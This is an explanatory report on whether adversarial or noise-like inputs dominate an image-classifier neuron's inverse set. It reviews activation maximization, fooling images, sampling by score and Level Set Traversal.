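# Do adversarial-looking inputs dominate a neuron's inverse set, and what do realism constraints change?

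## What is a neuron's inverse set, and what would it mean for adversarial inputs to dominate it?

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values. Each layer computes new numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer gives one score per class. A neuron, or unit, is one of those numbers. It may be the score for "volcano" before softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities), or the average response of a channel, which is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. A neuron's activation is its value for a given input. Training sets the weights used in these calculations automatically, so nobody specifies what a particular neuron is for, and finding out requires experiments.

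In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel studied what makes a neuron fire by showing a cat different images while recording one cell in its visual cortex. They found that the cell responded to oriented edges. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a similar method for artificial neurons, which is to run a large image collection through the network and look at the images that activate a neuron most, commonly the top nine. These natural reference images are the usual baseline for judging synthetic ones. However, the collection may lack the most informative images, and a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch.

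Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to drop the collection and search the space of all images, and named the method activation maximization. The search starts from random pixels. It computes the gradient of the activation, which gives, for every pixel, how much a small increase would raise or lower the neuron's value. It then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the value, and repeats:

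x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x

Here a is the activation, x the image and ε the step size. The search changes the image while keeping the network's weights fixed. Using this search to see what a neuron responds to is called feature visualization.

Without further restrictions, the result is often useless to look at. Nguyen and colleagues give an example using the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an older classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees high-frequency noise. A noise-like input is one that people cannot recognize as anything. Most later work on the method therefore adds a realism constraint, meaning any restriction that keeps the synthesized input close to real data. The mildest constraints penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The strongest use a generator, a second network that turns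 a short list of numbers (a code vector) into a realistic picture. The search then runs over code vectors and can only reach images the generator can produce.

### The definition, and the condition inside it

Activation maximization returns one extreme image. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, ask for something larger, namely every input that drives the neuron to a chosen level. For a neuron with activation function f, an input x belongs to the inverse set if

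z₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ z₂, and x is a valid input,

where z₁ and z₂ are two activation values picked by the investigator.

The activation range matters because a neuron can respond to different things at different strengths. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán sampled images for a CaffeNet neuron known as a face detector. Images that put its activation between 170 and 200 showed mostly human faces, while dog faces with fur appeared between 260 and 300. They would have missed the human faces if they had searched only for the maximum activation.

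Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's definition of the inverse set counts an input x as "valid" only if its pixel values lie in the permitted range, say 0 to 1, and x "is a natural looking image". On this reading, noise cannot dominate the inverse set because the definition excludes it, so the definition alone would settle the question in the title.

In this report, the unrestricted inverse set contains all inputs with permitted pixel values (or, for a language model, permitted tokens) that give the neuron an activation in the chosen range. The realistic inverse set contains only those that also look natural, and is the set Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán defined.

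Other fields have studied similar sets under other names. Researchers who try to prove properties of networks use the term "preimage" for all inputs that a network maps into a chosen set of outputs. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) bounds the inputs by a box but does not require them to look natural, which makes sense because a proof has to cover unnatural inputs too. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) studies level sets, each containing the images that produce a given activation value c. It defines them first over all images and then over only the images a generator can produce, and applies the idea to both artificial units and recordings from monkey visual cortex. Intersecting the level sets of many neurons gives metamers, which are inputs that produce nearly the same activations across a chosen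 layer as a given natural input, whatever they look like to a person.

### One neuron, worked through

For a very simple neuron the unrestricted set has an exact description. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán take a logistic unit, f(x) = σ(w·x + c). It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant c, and squeezes the total into the interval from 0 to 1 with the S-shaped function σ. Set z₂ = 1 and choose some z₁ between 0 and 1. The condition f(x) ≥ z₁ then becomes

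w·x + c ≥ σ⁻¹(z₁),

a linear inequality. Its solutions fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The permitted pixel values form a cube with one dimension per pixel, and the inverse set is the piece of the cube on the right side of the boundary.

For example, a neuron with two input pixels, each between 0 and 1, might compute f(x) = σ(4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1). For z₁ = 0.5, the condition is 4x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 1, and the boundary line cuts the unit square into two equal halves. For z₁ = 0.88, the right-hand side rises to about 3, and the set shrinks to a triangle in one corner with a sixteenth of the square's area. The highest activation any permitted input can reach is σ(3), about 0.95, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the set is empty for any z₁ above that. An upper limit z₂ within the reachable range would add a second line parallel to the first, and the set would be the strip between them.

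The inequality depends only on the weighted sum, not on how an image looks. Any change that preserves the sum also preserves the activation, such as raising x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.2 in the example. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 pixels and 783 independent directions of this kind. Starting from a handwritten digit with an intermediate activation, one can add a lot of meaningless visual detail along those directions and stay in the inverse set, as long as the pixels stay between 0 and 1. This doesn't require any fault in training. The freedom disappears only at the maximum activation, which a single image produces if no weight is zero. In that image, every pixel is fully on or fully off, depending on the sign of its weight.

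The example does not give the realistic set, because in it Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán require only that a valid image's pixel values be in range. Finding the realistic set would require intersecting the cut cube with the set of natural-looking images, and nobody has a formula for that set. For real networks they use a generator instead, so "natural-looking" means "something this generator can produce".

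In a deep network, the boundary is also no longer flat, because each layer bends it again. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* treats computing the exact preimage as intractable and approximates it with simpler shapes that lie inside it or enclose it. The box around the pixels is still needed, since *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) notes that without limits on the inputs the preimage is generally unbounded, as a half-space is.

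### What the set contains

Some members of the inverse set are the recognizable inputs an investigator hopes to find, which fit the neuron's apparent concept, such as pictures of erupting volcanoes for the "volcano" score. Others look like noise, such as the high-frequency "bell pepper". Still others look natural but don't fit the concept. These deserve more care than they usually get because they arise in two different ways.

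An adversarial example is an input altered so that the network's response changes while people see no relevant change. The standard case is a photograph of a school bus, modified slightly so that the network labels it an ostrich. The altered photograph belongs to the ostrich neuron's inverse set, but it still looks like a bus. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* notes that this procedure is close to feature visualization, since both increase a unit's activation, and that one difference is the image they start from. Some adversarial changes may exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in real data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. If so, the altered bus carries information about the network, though not about anything a person would call an ostrich.

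An unaltered image can also activate a neuron without matching its apparent concept. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) examined a neuron that seemed to detect dog fur and found among its natural reference images a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to fur. Another neuron in the paper responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, which leaves open whether the car is off the concept or the concept was wrong. A neuron's apparent concept is a person's guess from a handful of pictures, so it would be a mistake to call an unaltered photograph adversarial when it is evidence against that guess.

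The realism condition therefore removes noise but, by definition, not adversarial examples, since the doctored bus looks as natural as the original. A particular generator may or may not be able to produce such an image. "Adversarial-looking inputs" covers both the noise-like inputs and the adversarial examples, which Olah and colleagues suspect are closely related.

### Dominate in what sense?

Let S be the unrestricted inverse set at some activation level, and let A be the set of adversarial-looking inputs in S. A dominates S if it makes up most of S. Measuring this requires a weighting μ over inputs, and A's share is then μ(A)/μ(S). People who discuss the problem use at least three different weightings, often without saying which.

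In the plainest sense, adversarial inputs dominate the inverse set if they make up most of it by count, with every permitted image weighted equally. This is a claim about volume in pixel space, so it needs a mathematical argument or an estimate of how many images of each sort reach the activation level. A gallery of search results cannot establish it, because a search visits only a tiny fraction of the points in that space.

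A second way to weight the inverse set is by how often a search algorithm ends at each input. This is easy to measure by running the search many times, but the result depends on the algorithm as well as the neuron. Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images per unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. Most runs arrived at roughly the same prominent pattern, which they found interpretable. On larger classifiers, plain search tends to produce noise, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) still reports high-frequency artifacts when the target is a direction in a layer's activations rather than a single neuron. Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to operations that shrink the image inside the network, which imprint checkerboard patterns on the gradient. They also note that running the same ascent in different coordinates can change which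 maximum it reaches without changing the maxima themselves. Noisy search results are therefore poor evidence about the set's overall make-up, since they can change while the set stays the same.

The inverse set can also be weighted by how often inputs occur in real data. To do this, we pass a large sample of natural inputs through the network and examine those whose activation falls in the range. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the distribution of natural images with those below an activation threshold removed, and contrasts it with optimization toward a single peak. In high dimensions, a peak can be very different from a typical sample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. The paper calls the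 analogous failure in feature visualization a typical-set mismatch.

In this last sense, the share is undefined when no natural input falls in the activation range, because μ(S) is then zero. This may happen at the activations a search reaches. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, observe that feature visualizations usually produce substantially larger activations than natural images do. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used a model that predicts brain responses. They optimized images for a face-selective region and drove its predicted response to about four times that of a face photograph. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the activation level at one that natural inputs reach.

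People look at these pictures to learn what a network will do with ordinary inputs, and some have proposed using them to audit models. But the pictures may show inputs the network never receives in use, so an auditor could spend time on behaviour that will not occur and overlook behaviour that will. How serious this is depends partly on who supplies the inputs, since an attacker can deliberately feed in images that no camera would produce. The problem is also hard to check for, because nobody knows the right answer in advance for an ordinary neuron. One remedy is for researchers to train a known pattern, called a planted trigger, into a network and test whether the tool finds it.

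## Do unrecognizable inputs outnumber recognizable ones at a given activation?

If every permitted image counts equally, unrecognizable images vastly outnumber recognizable ones in pixel space as a whole. Whether they still do at a fixed activation depends on how sharply the neuron separates the two kinds. Researchers have estimated this for a few small classifiers, with mixed results. They found no recognizable digits among the images sampled for one digit classifier, but people accepted most of the high-scoring samples for another as the right digit.

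### How much freedom a fixed activation leaves

For a linear neuron with d inputs, fixing the activation imposes one equation and leaves d − 1 free directions, as in the earlier example of a logistic unit. An ImageNet classifier typically takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, which leaves 150,527 free directions.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for any smooth function. Wherever the gradient is not zero, at least one pixel affects the activation, and adjusting that pixel can cancel the effect of small changes to all the others, so the images with that activation form a curved surface with d − 1 dimensions. Many networks are not smooth everywhere because they use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network computes a different linear function in each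 of many regions of pixel space, and the linear argument holds exactly within each region. A change that preserves the activation in n neighbouring regions must satisfy n equations, which typically leaves d − n directions.

The dimension argument establishes that there is room for noise at every activation, but the share of noise depends on volume. Recognizable images also fill d dimensions, because a small enough change to any pixel of a recognizable digit leaves it recognizable. Even a perfect digit detector would have level sets of d − 1 dimensions, and at high activations they could contain only digits.

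### The base rate

Let r be the fraction of all permitted images that people can recognize. Let L be the number of times likelier a recognizable image is than an unrecognizable one to produce an activation in the chosen range. By Bayes' rule, the recognizable share of the images in that range is

rL / (rL + 1 − r).

The share reaches one half when L = (1 − r)/r, or about 1/r when r is small. So the rarer recognizable images are overall, the more selective the neuron has to be.

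How small r is depends on what counts as recognizable. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits uses grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. For images in this format, a strict criterion might require every pixel to be close to its value in a clean template, within a band that covers a quarter of the brightness range. A random image passes with probability 4⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁷². Allowing a billion billion different templates would raise this only to about 10⁻⁴⁵⁴. A loose criterion might accept a "1" whenever the 80 or so pixels of its stroke are all in the brighter half of the range, whatever surrounds them. A random image passes with probability 2⁻⁸⁰ for one fixed stroke, or roughly 10⁻²⁰ if the stroke can have any of ten thousand positions and slants. Both criteria are invented for illustration, and an experiment on what people can see in noise might give a different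 result.

With r = 10⁻²⁰, the recognizable share is only 0.001% for a neuron with L = 10¹⁵, one half at L = 10²⁰, and 99% at L = 10²². We can't tell from test accuracy which case applies, because an ordinary test set compares digits only with other digits, not with noise.

Nearly all images that pass the loose test are digits buried in heavy noise, which nobody would mistake for scanned handwriting. Recognizable images can therefore make up most of an unrestricted inverse set even when natural-looking ones are a vanishingly small fraction of it.

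L also changes with the activation. The contributions of many random pixels tend to average out, so most noise inputs produce activations near a few typical values, and few produce extreme ones. If a neuron's weights resemble a digit, L can grow very quickly as the activation rises.

### Counting images by their score

Drawing images at random would not measure any of this, because almost all of them land at the same few scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, borrowed a method that physicists use to count how many arrangements of a system have each energy. Here an image takes the place of the arrangement, and a classifier's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) takes the place of the energy. The procedure is a guided random walk through pixel space:

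1. Divide the scores into bins one unit wide. For each bin, keep an estimate S of the logarithm of the number of images in it, and a tally H of visits. Both start at zero.
2. Start from a real test image. Use the gradient to propose a pixel change that is likely to lead to a bin with a lower S.
3. Accept the move from x to x′ with probability min(1, e^(S(x) − S(x′)) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)), where q is the probability of proposing a move. The first factor favours bins that appear to hold few images, and the second corrects for the bias that the gradient introduces.
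4. Add a fixed increment to S, and one to H, for the bin where the walk now stands.
5. Once the visits are roughly even across bins, reset H, halve the increment and repeat.

An unguided walk would spend time in each bin in proportion to the bin's size. If dividing each bin's sampling weight by its estimated size makes the visits even, the estimates must be right up to a common factor. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) uses the original Wang-Landau algorithm to count weight settings by their loss, and describes how the algorithm pushes the walk away from regions it has already visited.

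The original version changes pixels at random. On the MNIST classifier described below, it covered only scores from about −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took around ten days. With gradient proposals, the walk covered −55 to 18 within two rounds.

To check the method, Liu and colleagues shrank the digits to 5-by-5 black-and-white images. There are only 2²⁵ of these, about 34 million, so they could run every one through a small network and count the scores. After normalization, the sampled histogram matched the true one almost exactly. This is good evidence that the method counts correctly for images this small, but they don't prove that the combination of the two techniques converges in general.

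Liu and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network to distinguish full-size zeros from ones, with a positive score meaning "1". It reached 97.8% accuracy on test digits, whose scores lay between −20 and 12. Most possible images scored around −55, which the network would classify very confidently as "0". The researchers grouped images by score and drew 200 from each group, leaving 50,000 pixel changes between draws to make them independent. They found no recognizable digits in the high-scoring and low-scoring groups they inspected. More of the images had black backgrounds as the score rose, which suggests that the network relied partly on background darkness to identify a one.

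Finding no recognizable images in 200 independent draws from a group puts their true share of that group below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If the share is p, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 1.5%. The draws may be less independent than intended, because the gradient concentrates the changes on certain pixels. But even if they were equivalent to only 20 independent draws, the limit would be about 14%. That is enough to conclude that unrecognizable images formed the majority of what the sampler reached, though 200 draws are too few to distinguish a share of 1% from one of 10⁻²⁰.

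The published ratios are less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that images with scores in and near the test digits' range are rarer than the majority by factors from e²⁰⁰⁰, at a score of −20, to e⁵⁵⁰⁰, at 18. But only 256⁷⁸⁴ images of this format exist, or about e⁴³⁴⁷. No bin can hold more than that, and every bin the walk has visited holds at least one, so the ratio between two visited bins cannot exceed e⁴³⁴⁷, and e⁵⁵⁰⁰ cannot be a literal ratio of counts. The large increments that early rounds add to S may have caused an overshoot that later rounds had not yet corrected. The e²⁰⁰⁰ figure is below the limit, but it comes from the same histogram, so it may be unreliable too.

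The abstract of *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes only the qualitative claim that the network gives most unrecognizable images very negative scores. Even a correct ratio would not settle whether unrecognizable images outnumber recognizable ones at a given score, because it compares the total number of images at two scores and doesn't measure how many at either score are recognizable. The inspected images are the relevant evidence for that.

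Liu and colleagues also sampled a ResNet-18, a deeper network that classified every test digit correctly. The walk reached similar unrecognizable patterns, but it had not converged, and they drew no conclusion about the network's counts.

### Some networks give a different answer

*OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by most of the same team, added human judgments. People rated how well each sampled image matched the digit "1" on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating in each bin estimated the share of correct images there. The small convolutional network again scored 0, at logits from 9 to 12. For a ResNet trained on digits with added random noise, the average was 0.83 at a logit of 40 and rose to 0.90 at 43. Its high-scoring images generally looked like a one with noise on top, as we would expect from the loose criterion above.

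If we read the 0.90 as a share, the base-rate formula gives L ≈ 9/r. If r is 10⁻²⁰, this network must then separate ones from noise by a factor of at least 10²⁰. Unrecognizable images therefore need not dominate at every activation, even when every image counts equally.

It is harder to say why this network did better. Training on noise may have taught it to reject noise, but sampling problems left no plain ResNet for comparison. The small convolutional network still scored almost zero after the same kind of noise training. A multi-layer perceptron (a simpler network without convolutions) did fairly well without any added noise, with an average rating of 0.48 at a logit of 14 and 0.73 at 17. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had learned to look for a zero with black and white swapped, which has a bright centre and can pass for a one.

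The original algorithm could instead overstate the share of real digits, because it begins each round from a real test digit and a walk that mixed slowly could stay near such digits. *OMNIINPUT* compares it with a second sampler, but only on a different network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The two samplers produced similar-looking images for that network.

That network distinguished airplanes from automobiles with 93.34% accuracy. Liu and colleagues examined about 100 images in each of 299 bins and found them generally unrecognizable even at extreme scores, though the count had not converged. They also tested classifiers for all 10 CIFAR-10 classes and for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Unlike the two-class digit networks, these classifiers gave a large number of images the near-certain outputs typical of real test photographs. For the two CIFAR-10 classes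 they examined, the estimated share of correct images was again zero.

Replacing the human raters with software would make such studies easier to scale up, but the results can be badly wrong. Liu and colleagues tried the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones, with lower values meaning closer. The small convolutional network's images at a logit of 12 had no visible digit and people rated them 0, yet they scored slightly better (346) than the noise-trained ResNet's images at a logit of 43 (360), which people rated 0.90.

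### Natural-looking images of something else

An input can be recognizable without fitting the neuron's concept. Balasubramanian and colleagues demonstrate this with Level Set Traversal, an algorithm that starts from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and gradually turns it into a near-copy of a photograph of another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence.

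At each step, the algorithm takes the difference Δx between the target photograph and the current image. It also computes g, the gradient of the loss for the goose class, which points in the direction that reduces the network's confidence fastest. It then removes the part of Δx that lies along g and moves a little way along what is left:

Δx⊥ = η (Δx − (g·Δx / ‖g‖²) g), with η = 0.01.

To first order, this leaves the confidence unchanged. Small errors still build up because the level set curves, so each step also includes a correction of at most 0.002 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that raises the confidence again. The algorithm runs for up to 400 steps and stops early if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below that of the original photograph.

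In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, the correction reduced the typical pixel error between the final image and the target from 0.093 to 0.008. The final "terrier" is thus a photograph of a terrier plus a slight pattern that keeps the network classifying it as "goose", as in a typical adversarial example. Level Set Traversal also produces an unbroken path of images between the two photographs, which the network confidently classifies as "goose" throughout.

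Balasubramanian and colleagues ran it on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five random targets for each. They tested two architectures: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each, they compared a normally trained version with one adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel.

| Network | Pixel error against target | Perceptual distance from target | Confidence in original photograph | Average confidence along straight path | Average confidence over triangle |
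|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The pixel error of 0.008 for the normal ResNet-50 corresponds to about two brightness levels out of 255, a difference people can hardly see. The perceptual distance, which uses another network's activations to estimate how different two images look, is also close to zero. Adversarial training makes a close copy harder to reach. Some outputs of the adversarially trained DeiT-S have visible traces of the starting photograph, although they still look much more like the target.

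The last two columns describe the shape of the high-confidence region. The path consists of all blends of the original photograph and the final image. The normal ResNet-50's confidence in the original class averages 0.96 along these paths, even though a blend of a goose and a terrier resembles neither very well. The triangle consists of all three-way blends of the original and two final images, and there the average drops to 0.56. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this structure star-like, with high-confidence paths running from the original photograph at the centre toward each target. Confidence collapses just beyond the final image on each path. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averages 0.83 over the triangle, so it also confidently classifies more of the space between the paths as "goose", and training it to resist tiny changes evidently did not stop it from ignoring very large ones.

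Ordinary adversarial examples do not reveal this structure. Balasubramanian and colleagues altered photographs so that the normal ResNet-50 gave them a chosen wrong class, then blended each one with a genuine photograph of that class. Across 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in the class fell almost to zero partway between the two images.

If Level Set Traversal works for any target, every photograph from ImageNet's other 999 classes has a near-copy that the network classifies as a goose with high confidence. If we count one near-copy per photograph, the natural-looking images in the "goose" set that don't show a goose would outnumber those that do by hundreds to one. This estimate extrapolates from a sample of pairs and doesn't measure volume, which might be small if the spokes are thin. But it suggests that natural-looking images that don't fit the concept exist in practically every direction.

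The experiment also holds the "goose" probability after softmax steady, whereas an inverse set is defined by a fixed activation. That probability depends on all the class scores, so the "goose" score before softmax could change along the path if the other scores changed with it. The images are all confidently classified as "goose" but may not share an activation.

### Is it reasonable to count every image equally?

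The counts for digits and CIFAR images weight every pixel array equally, but no camera, scanner or user supplies every array with equal probability. A network could therefore do its job well while giving absurd scores to noise. Equal weighting also makes the result depend on arbitrary choices of format. Doubling the width and height of the digit images would change the strict-criterion value of r from about 10⁻⁴⁷² to about 10⁻¹⁸⁸⁸, although the digits would look the same to a person. If the inputs were random code vectors for a good image generator instead of random pixels, nearly all the resulting images would look natural.

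Liu and colleagues reply in *OMNIINPUT* that without prior knowledge of what a network will receive, every possible input should count equally. They add that pre-defined test sets carry the biases of the people who collect them, and that a hidden trigger that looks like noise could cause a driving system to fail catastrophically. The risk of triggers is a good reason to examine inputs outside the test set, but a weak reason to weight all inputs equally. An attacker needs only one harmful input and can use the gradient to find it, so the share of pixel space that such inputs occupy hardly matters.

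A better defence of equal weighting is that it lets us compare networks on the same measure. The small convolutional network and the noise-trained ResNet both do well on test digits, but they differ greatly under equal weighting. That difference is informative even for someone who doesn't care about the absolute share of noise.

Sampling can also be efficient with a more relevant weighting. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* estimates how often a model produces a rare output when its inputs follow a chosen distribution p. The method draws inputs from another distribution q that produces the output more often, and multiplies each hit by p(x)/q(x). An input that is a thousand times as likely under q as under p therefore counts as a thousandth of a hit. In principle, the same correction would work for a neuron's inverse set, with p as the distribution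 of natural images, but it requires a formula for p, and nobody has one for natural images.

### Hidden neurons and larger networks

All of these measurements concern class outputs. The dimension argument and the base-rate formula also apply to neurons in hidden layers, but the measured shares do not carry over. Random noise often contains weak edges, so for a unit that detects edges, L may stay close to 1 over much of the unit's range, and noise would dominate even more heavily. A hidden unit that responds to faces might behave more like a class score. Settling this would require a separate count for each kind of neuron. It would also require deciding what concept each hidden neuron represents, whereas a class output's concept is given by its label.

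The counts also cover only small images. An ImageNet input has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, and Liu and colleagues left inputs of that size to future samplers. No such count for a full-size ImageNet classifier seems to have appeared since. *Model-diff* (2024) extends the approach to comparing two language models and also leaves faster sampling to future work. For large image networks, the claim that noise makes up most of an inverse set by count therefore rests on the base rate and on extrapolation from small classifiers. For at least one of those classifiers, the opposite was true at high scores.

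## What does an unconstrained search find, and does the network process it like a photograph?

An unconstrained search finds an input in which thousands of tiny pixel changes together raise the activation. On large image classifiers, the result usually looks like noise. But researchers have obtained recognizable pictures from similar networks by changing how the search moves through pixel space, so the noise depends on the search as well as the network. Even then, the network may not process these pictures like photographs. In the first two thirds of one classifier's layers, visualizations of a class resembled photographs of that class only about as much as photographs of other classes did.

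### How gradient ascent reaches inputs that random sampling misses

At each step, activation maximization moves all the pixels a little along the gradient, which it computes by backpropagation, working backwards from the neuron to the pixels one layer at a time. If a pixel leaves the permitted range, the search resets it to the nearest permitted value. The search continues until the activation stops rising or the steps run out. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 steps. They point out that the procedure is only meant to find a local maximum, an image whose activation no small change can increase. Some other image may have a much higher activation.

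A linear neuron shows why this search is so effective. Suppose it has 10,000 input pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The gradient is the list of weights. If we change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, each change adds 0.01 to the activation, so the activation rises by 100. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see. If we choose the direction of each change at random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the activation typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

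Random sampling would practically never find the aligned change, which is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹⁰) possible patterns of signs. The chance that a random pattern adds even 10 to the activation is below one in 10²³. Gradient ascent finds the aligned change in a single step. Its advantage over random changes grows with image size, because aligned changes add up in proportion to the number of pixels and random ones only in proportion to its square root. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an aligned change has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one. An image found by gradient ascent can therefore be very unrepresentative of the inverse set it belongs to.

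A deep network built with ReLU is linear within each region of pixel space, though not overall, so aligned changes add up over short distances as they do in the linear example. But the linear example doesn't explain why the result looks like noise. A linear neuron's gradient equals its weights, so if the weights form a digit, the search produces that digit.

### From class images to fooling images

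Erhan and colleagues found interpretable patterns in small networks, but wrote that it was perhaps unrealistic to hope for a simple picture of a higher-layer unit once images became larger. Geirhos and colleagues quote this passage.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They looked for the image I that maximizes

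S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S is the class score before softmax and the second term, an L2 penalty, discourages large pixel values. They had subtracted the average training image from the data, so the penalty pulls the result towards that average. If the score were linear, S(I) = w·I + b, the best image would be w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights. For the real network they used gradient ascent, starting from the average image.

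Simonyan and colleagues maximized the class score rather than the softmax probability because the search can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. For example, a score of 10 gives a probability of 95.7% if the other 999 classes all score 0, and more than 99.999% if they all score −10. When they maximized the probability instead, the images were less clear. *Feature Visualization* reports the same result but suggests another possible cause, that softmax makes the optimization harder.

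The penalized images contained some recognizable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Simonyan and colleagues did not report how confidently the network classified them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune repeated the procedure with minor changes and produced mostly unrecognizable images that the network still classified with 99.99% confidence. They called these fooling images.

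Their main experiments used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. At every iteration, it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image.

Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel value starts as random noise and changes independently. In the indirect version, a small network computes every pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to give symmetrical and repetitive patterns. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognizable pictures with this method, and the researchers hoped it would produce them here too.

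They tested LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, and a version of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with an error rate of 42.6%. These were the median confidences:

| Images | LeNet (digits) | AlexNet (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved pixel by pixel | 99.99% after 200 generations | 21.59% after 20,000 generations |
| Evolved as regular patterns | 99.99% after 200 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
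| Real photographs, correctly classified | not reported | 86.7% |

The evolved digits were unrecognizable with both methods. On ImageNet, pixel-by-pixel evolution reached at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. The linear example suggests that this happened because random changes mostly cancel out, and these images had 196,608 values each, compared with 784 for the digits. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence for the classes that Nguyen and colleagues illustrated. The low median confidence from evolution therefore probably reflects a weak search rather than a shortage of noise-like images that AlexNet would classify confidently.

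As in the "goose" experiment, these percentages are softmax probabilities, so the results do not compare noise and photographs at a fixed activation.

The regular patterns contained recognizable features of their classes. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything typical of it. Removing some of the repeated elements from an image often lowered the network's confidence slightly. They concluded that the network relied more on parts and textures than on the overall structure of objects, since a real remote control has a limited number of buttons.

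Many of the patterns also worked on other networks. When the researchers trained a second AlexNet from a different random start, each network gave the same top label to about 64% of the images evolved for the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, the figure was 17% to 21%. Chance agreement among 1,000 classes would be far lower, so the patterns cannot all be quirks of one set of weights. But most of the images that transferred between the two AlexNets had lower confidence on the second network, so the search had also exploited some quirks of the first.

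Adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues trained 15 LeNet networks in succession this way, and evolution still found new fooling images, with median confidences between 73% and 99.97%. For AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures to the extra class. It had learned to detect the style of the patterns, and may not have learned to reject unrecognizable images in general.

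Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier only has to separate its classes. It divides up all of pixel space, including regions far from any training image, and it can assign high confidence to an input deep inside a class's region even if that input looks nothing like the class. A model that also estimated the probability of the image itself could discount such inputs.

### Where the high-frequency patterns come from

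That explanation accounts for strange images with high scores, but not for their fine, grainy texture. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues attribute the texture partly to strided convolution and pooling, which shrink the image.

A convolution applies the same small set of weights at many positions. With a stride of 2, it moves two pixels at a time. If its window is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Except at the edges, odd-numbered pixels fall in two windows and even-numbered pixels in one. Backpropagation adds the contributions from every window that contains a pixel, so odd-numbered pixels tend to have larger gradients. In two dimensions, this produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

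Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect. As Simonyan and colleagues describe, backpropagation passes the gradient only to that value, so in a two-by-two block the other three values get no gradient. A deep network repeats these operations at several scales, and the search adds the resulting patterns to the image at every step.

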